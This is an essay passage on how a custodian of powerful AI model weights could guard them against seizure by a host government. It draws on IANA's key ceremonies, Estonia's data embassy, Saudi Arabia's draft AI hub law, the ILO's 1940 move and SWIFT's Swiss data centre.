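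IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven volunteers to take part before the sealed device that holds the root key will work. The volunteers come from outside the organizations that run the root, and enough of them must stay present while the device is active. If the devices fail, five of seven recovery shares rebuild a second key, which protects the backups. Each holder of a recovery share must prove once a year that they still have it. A custodian could copy all of these rules.

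However, the system divides trust among people much more than among countries. The volunteers come from around the world, but both secure facilities are in the United States, one in California and the other in Virginia. The cards that activate the devices stay there too. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* explains that one safe in the ceremony room holds these credentials and another holds the devices. The volunteers take home only the keys to the deposit boxes that hold the cards. The cards' PIN adds no protection, because it is published in the policy. American officials with a warrant could therefore probably drill open the boxes and use the root key without any volunteer's consent.

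The internet can tolerate this because people would soon notice any widespread misuse of the key, and IANA could replace it. A custodian might never learn that someone had copied its weights, so its share-holders should keep their shares in their own countries.

In April 2020, when the pandemic prevented most travel, several of IANA's volunteers sent their deposit-box keys to its staff and followed the ceremony by video. IANA also changed its policy that month so it could prepare signatures further ahead than usual. These measures were sensible, but the staff briefly had everything the volunteers were supposed to keep from them. A custodian's charter should specify what happens if its share-holders can't meet, because anyone who can waive the threshold in an emergency effectively holds the whole key.

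### Five hosts and some invented odds

The following odds are invented, but they show how much splitting a key can achieve. Suppose five host countries have one share each, any three shares unlock the weights, and each host has a 10 per cent chance over ten years of being compelled to give up its share. If these events are independent, the chance that at least three hosts give way is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

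or about 0.9 per cent. (There are ten ways to choose three hosts out of five, and five ways to choose four.) With a single host, the risk would be 10 per cent.

If there is also a 5 per cent chance that one great power presses three of the hosts at once and gets all three shares, the risk becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8 per cent. This removes more than half of the benefit of splitting custody, although the custodian still has five hosts and the same threshold.

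Adding hosts would barely help. With seven hosts and a threshold of four, the risk would fall to about 0.3 per cent if the hosts were independent. But if the great power could press four of them at once, again with a 5 per cent chance, the total would still be about 5.3 per cent. Choosing hosts that depend on different powers would help more. If the great power could reach only two of the original five, it would still need a third share, and the total risk would be about 2.2 per cent.

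If custody were split among Canada, Switzerland, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, American pressure could plausibly reach three of the five at once, because all of them export a great deal to the United States and all but Switzerland are its military allies. Replacing three of them with India, Brazil and South Africa would reduce this problem without removing it. In August 2025 the United States put pressure on two of those countries in the same month by raising its tariffs on many Indian and Brazilian goods to 50 per cent.

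Shares can also go missing, or their holders can refuse to use them. If that happens to three of the five shares, the custodian cannot open the file with the other two. The table compares this risk with the risk of capture, assuming that each host also has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing or withholding its share.

| Who can unlock the weights | Capture, if hosts are independent | Capture, if one power may press three hosts | Lockout |
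|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 10% | Does not apply | 10% |
| Any two of five | 8.1% | 12.7% | 0.05% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Any four of five | 0.05% | 1.0% | 8.1% |

A threshold of four appears to protect very well against capture, but two missing shares would then cause a lockout. A hostile government could cause one by persuading hosts to withhold their shares. Including rivals such as the United States and China among the holders would make one power less likely to collect enough shares, but it would also make some holders more likely to refuse to cooperate in a crisis.

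IANA's policy covers the loss of recovery shares and even of every copy of the root key, since IANA can make a new one. A custodian that could no longer decrypt any copy of its model would have to train it again. But while it still had a working copy, it could encrypt that copy with a new key and hand out new shares, which is a good reason to check every year that all the holders still have their shares.

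### Why a running system is harder to protect

Threshold custody protects weights in storage. The root key is well suited to this method because IANA needs the key for only a few hours a year. A custodian that answers questions day and night must keep its weights decrypted, so a government that seizes its machines intact may not need any shares. The root key is also only 2,048 bits long, so it fits inside a sealed, tamper-resistant device, while a two-terabyte model is about eight billion times as large and runs on many chips at once.

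Share-holders could still limit what one government can do to a running system. For example, the machines could reject any change to the guardrail's threshold α unless three holders had signed it. A government could then not loosen the guardrail by compelling the custodian's director alone. The machines could also be built to shut down unless three holders renewed their permission every day. This would make it harder for a host to keep using seized machines, but the host could still copy the weights before the machines shut down. Any three holders could also stop the service by not renewing their permission.

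A more ambitious design would divide the model itself. Large models consist of layers, each of which passes its results to the next, so five countries could each run a fifth of them and none would have the whole system. The model would then work only when all five sites did. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of closing, there would be a 41 per cent chance of losing at least one. The design would also be slow for a chatbot. If data took 0.3 seconds to travel round the five sites, and the model produced one word on each trip, an answer of a thousand words would take five minutes. Delay might be less of a problem for Scientist AI, because a Predictor that returned only a probability might need just one trip. But a country with several of the parts might be able to train replacements for the rest, probably for much less than the cost of a new model.

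### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

A custodian also needs somewhere safe to keep its encrypted copies. A data embassy is a data centre in one country that holds another state's data under that state's control. Estonia, which runs most of its public services online and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, created the first one. Its diplomats had previously carried hard drives of important state data to Estonian embassies, according to ITPro's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion*. Estonia chose Luxembourg partly because small countries tend to be flexible and partly because Luxembourg had data centres with the highest reliability rating.

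The two prime ministers signed an agreement on 20 June 2017. Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, printed it with the approval bill, *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017). According to the explanatory notes, the centre is not legally an embassy and the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations does not apply to it. Estonia wanted a separate treaty because nobody knew whether that convention would protect servers. Laura Kask, an Estonian legal adviser, says in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out.

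Under the agreement, Luxembourg's officials may not search or requisition the premises, the equipment or the data. The data count as Estonian state archives, which avoids the argument over whether a digital file is a document. Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own sites. The agreement has no general security clause like Article 26 of CERN's agreement with Switzerland. But it gives no immunity to individuals, so a technician who works there has no special protection against Luxembourg's courts.

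Luxembourg's officials normally need Estonia's approval to enter, but Article 3 presumes that approval in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. The agreement does not define these emergencies, so the officials on the scene would have to judge whether one existed. The risk is small for a land register, but a minister could argue that a powerful AI was itself the emergency. If officials came in, a custodian that ran its AI in Luxembourg could lose the weights, while one that kept only encrypted files there, with the shares of the key elsewhere, would lose little.

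Either country can terminate the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then give the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorized representative. If it can't identify one, it must protect them as it does its own archives until a legal representative appears. The Bank for International Settlements had no comparable rule in March 1939, when it carried out an order that Czechoslovak officials had signed under German occupation. Luxembourg would still have to decide which Estonian government was legal, but it would have a duty to wait until it knew.

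Estonia backs up ten important datasets at its data embassy in Luxembourg, including its population, land and business registers, according to e-Estonia (2020). A custodian's model weights would be easier to back up, because they change only when it trains a new version. Luxembourg's notes mention that international organizations already had data centres in the country, so a treaty-based custodian could ask for similar terms. A nonprofit like LawZero would probably need a government to sign on its behalf.

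### Newer models, and who can override them

Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, and other governments now want to apply the idea to computing as well as storage. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company, offers a framework for such agreements that covers political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and day-to-day operation. It recommends logging every request for access by the host, having a joint commission review the records, and rehearsing a move to another site. It also suggests time-limited guarantees that a host will not displace its guest when the host's own demand for computing surges.

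These are useful suggestions, particularly the rehearsals. Under the framework, governments should be clear about immunities and access, but it does not specify who may enter in an emergency or who decides that there is one. Governments that used it as a checklist could therefore leave out emergency entry, the issue that matters most to a custodian.

Saudi Arabia has gone further and drafted a law. Its communications regulator, CST (2025), invited comments on a Global AI Hub Law between 14 April and 14 May 2025. It would allow three kinds of data centre:

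- In a private hub, a foreign government would run its own centre, with immunities set out in a bilateral agreement.
- In an extended hub, an approved operator would run the centre under a similar agreement and follow the foreign country's law.
- In a virtual hub, a local provider would host customers' data under the law of the customers' home country.

According to *KSA* (O'Connell, 2025), Saudi officials could enter a private hub only to deal with critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency. As in Luxembourg, officials might treat a powerful AI as such an emergency. In a virtual hub, the authorities could also act if they reasonably thought the hosting might harm Saudi Arabia or any other state.

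The Council of Ministers, Saudi Arabia's cabinet, would have the broadest power. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* explains that the cabinet could end any of these arrangements to protect national security or if diplomatic relations broke down. The law's protections would then last another 120 days, or longer if the notice said so, while the guest moved out. A custodian should try to negotiate a longer period, since Luxembourg gives Estonia about six times as long. The law was still a draft when the World Economic Forum discussed it in May 2026, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* also says it had not taken effect.

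A host's promises do not protect a data centre from other countries' weapons. Drones struck Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026, disrupting airports and a stock market, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*. Encrypted copies in distant countries protect against such attacks better than any clause declaring the site inviolable.

### The ILO's move to Montréal

Institutions have also left a host country when staying became too dangerous or inconvenient. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions, was based in Geneva when Germany defeated France in June 1940. Switzerland was neutral, but Axis powers and defeated France now surrounded it, and the ILO risked losing contact with most of its members. Its American director, John Winant, hoped to move it to the United States, but the US government declined. Canada agreed to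 take the ILO, and McGill University in Montréal gave it rooms.

About forty officials made the journey that summer, a small part of the pre-war staff. The ILO worked from Montréal for the rest of the war and returned to Geneva in 1948. It had left a neutral country for one at war with Germany because reaching its members mattered more to it than its host's neutrality. A custodian in Switzerland might face the same choice if a war cut it off from its users or from electricity and spare parts.

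The move worked because the ILO depended mainly on its officials' knowledge, some files and its reputation, and neither the German nor the Swiss government had much reason to keep these in Geneva. A host would be much less willing to let a custodian leave with a powerful AI, and other governments might compete to receive it or try to stop the move. Winant also had to find a new host after the crisis had begun, and his first choice refused. A custodian should have a signed agreement with a second host before it needs to move.

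### SWIFT's Swiss data centre

SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, moved data but kept its seat in Belgium. It used to store copies of its messages at two centres, in the Netherlands and Virginia. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain messages from the Virginia centre to investigate terrorist funding. The New York Times revealed this in June 2006, and European data protection authorities concluded that SWIFT had broken European law by complying with the subpoenas.

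SWIFT announced in 2007 that it would open a centre in Switzerland and keep messages between European banks in Europe. The change took effect at the end of 2009, three and a half years after the newspaper report. After that, the Treasury could no longer get those messages with a subpoena in Virginia, so the United States had to negotiate with the EU. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010. Under a second, which took effect that August, the Treasury can request the data, and Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each request.

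Moving the data therefore did not end American access, but it gave Europeans a say in the terms. A custodian could gain something similar by moving its query records out of an American cloud. This would not protect it from sanctions, however. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks in November 2018, when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, even though the EU opposed them.

### What could leave in time

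SWIFT needed years to reorganize its data centres while its business continued normally, but a custodian might have only 120 days, or one night, to move. Its weights would be the easiest thing to move, since a two-terabyte model fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. But a custodian that slowed its outgoing data to stop thieves would need months to send the weights over its own network. It would have to lift that limit during the crisis or let someone carry a drive out of the building. Keeping encrypted copies abroad from the beginning would be safer.

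The machines are much bulkier. Ten thousand H100 chips fill 1,250 standard servers, which weigh about 160 tonnes without their racks, cables or cooling equipment. Two large cargo aircraft could carry them, but the new site would need up to 13 megawatts of power for the servers alone, and few countries have a suitable empty building. The custodian might also need an American licence to move the chips to another country, and the host could stop the trucks on the way to the airport.

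A custodian could restart on far fewer chips than it normally uses. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the weights, and 32 would leave some room for calculations. These 32 chips fit in four servers that weigh about half a tonne. A standby site of this size would have only 0.3 per cent of the custodian's normal computing power, but it could answer urgent questions, for example about an epidemic. (A thief could also run a stolen copy on four servers.)

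Engineers may be harder to replace than machines. The standby site would need engineers who already knew the system and lived outside the host country, because the host could call up its citizens for military service, and other engineers might refuse to leave their families behind. The ILO had weeks to get its officials out in 1940, but a custodian's engineers might have less time.

If officials were already at the gate, the custodian could not move anything large, but it could switch off the machines, which clears their working memory, and erase the local keys to its encrypted drives. This would take minutes. Three holders of key shares elsewhere could then unlock a copy of the weights at the standby site. The host might treat the erasure as sabotage, so the host-state agreement should explicitly permit it. The plan works only if the host has not already copied the weights and enough holders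 are beyond its reach.

Someone would still have to decide when to leave. The ILO's founding text placed its office at the seat of the League of Nations in Geneva, so the ILO treated Montréal as a temporary base. A custodian's treaty could name a second seat and let the member states move there by majority vote, without counting the host's vote. A director who could act alone would be faster, but a foreign government could then threaten or bribe that one person into moving the system within its reach. The treaty might instead let the director erase the local copy immediately, but require three share-holders to agree before anyone restarted the system elsewhere.
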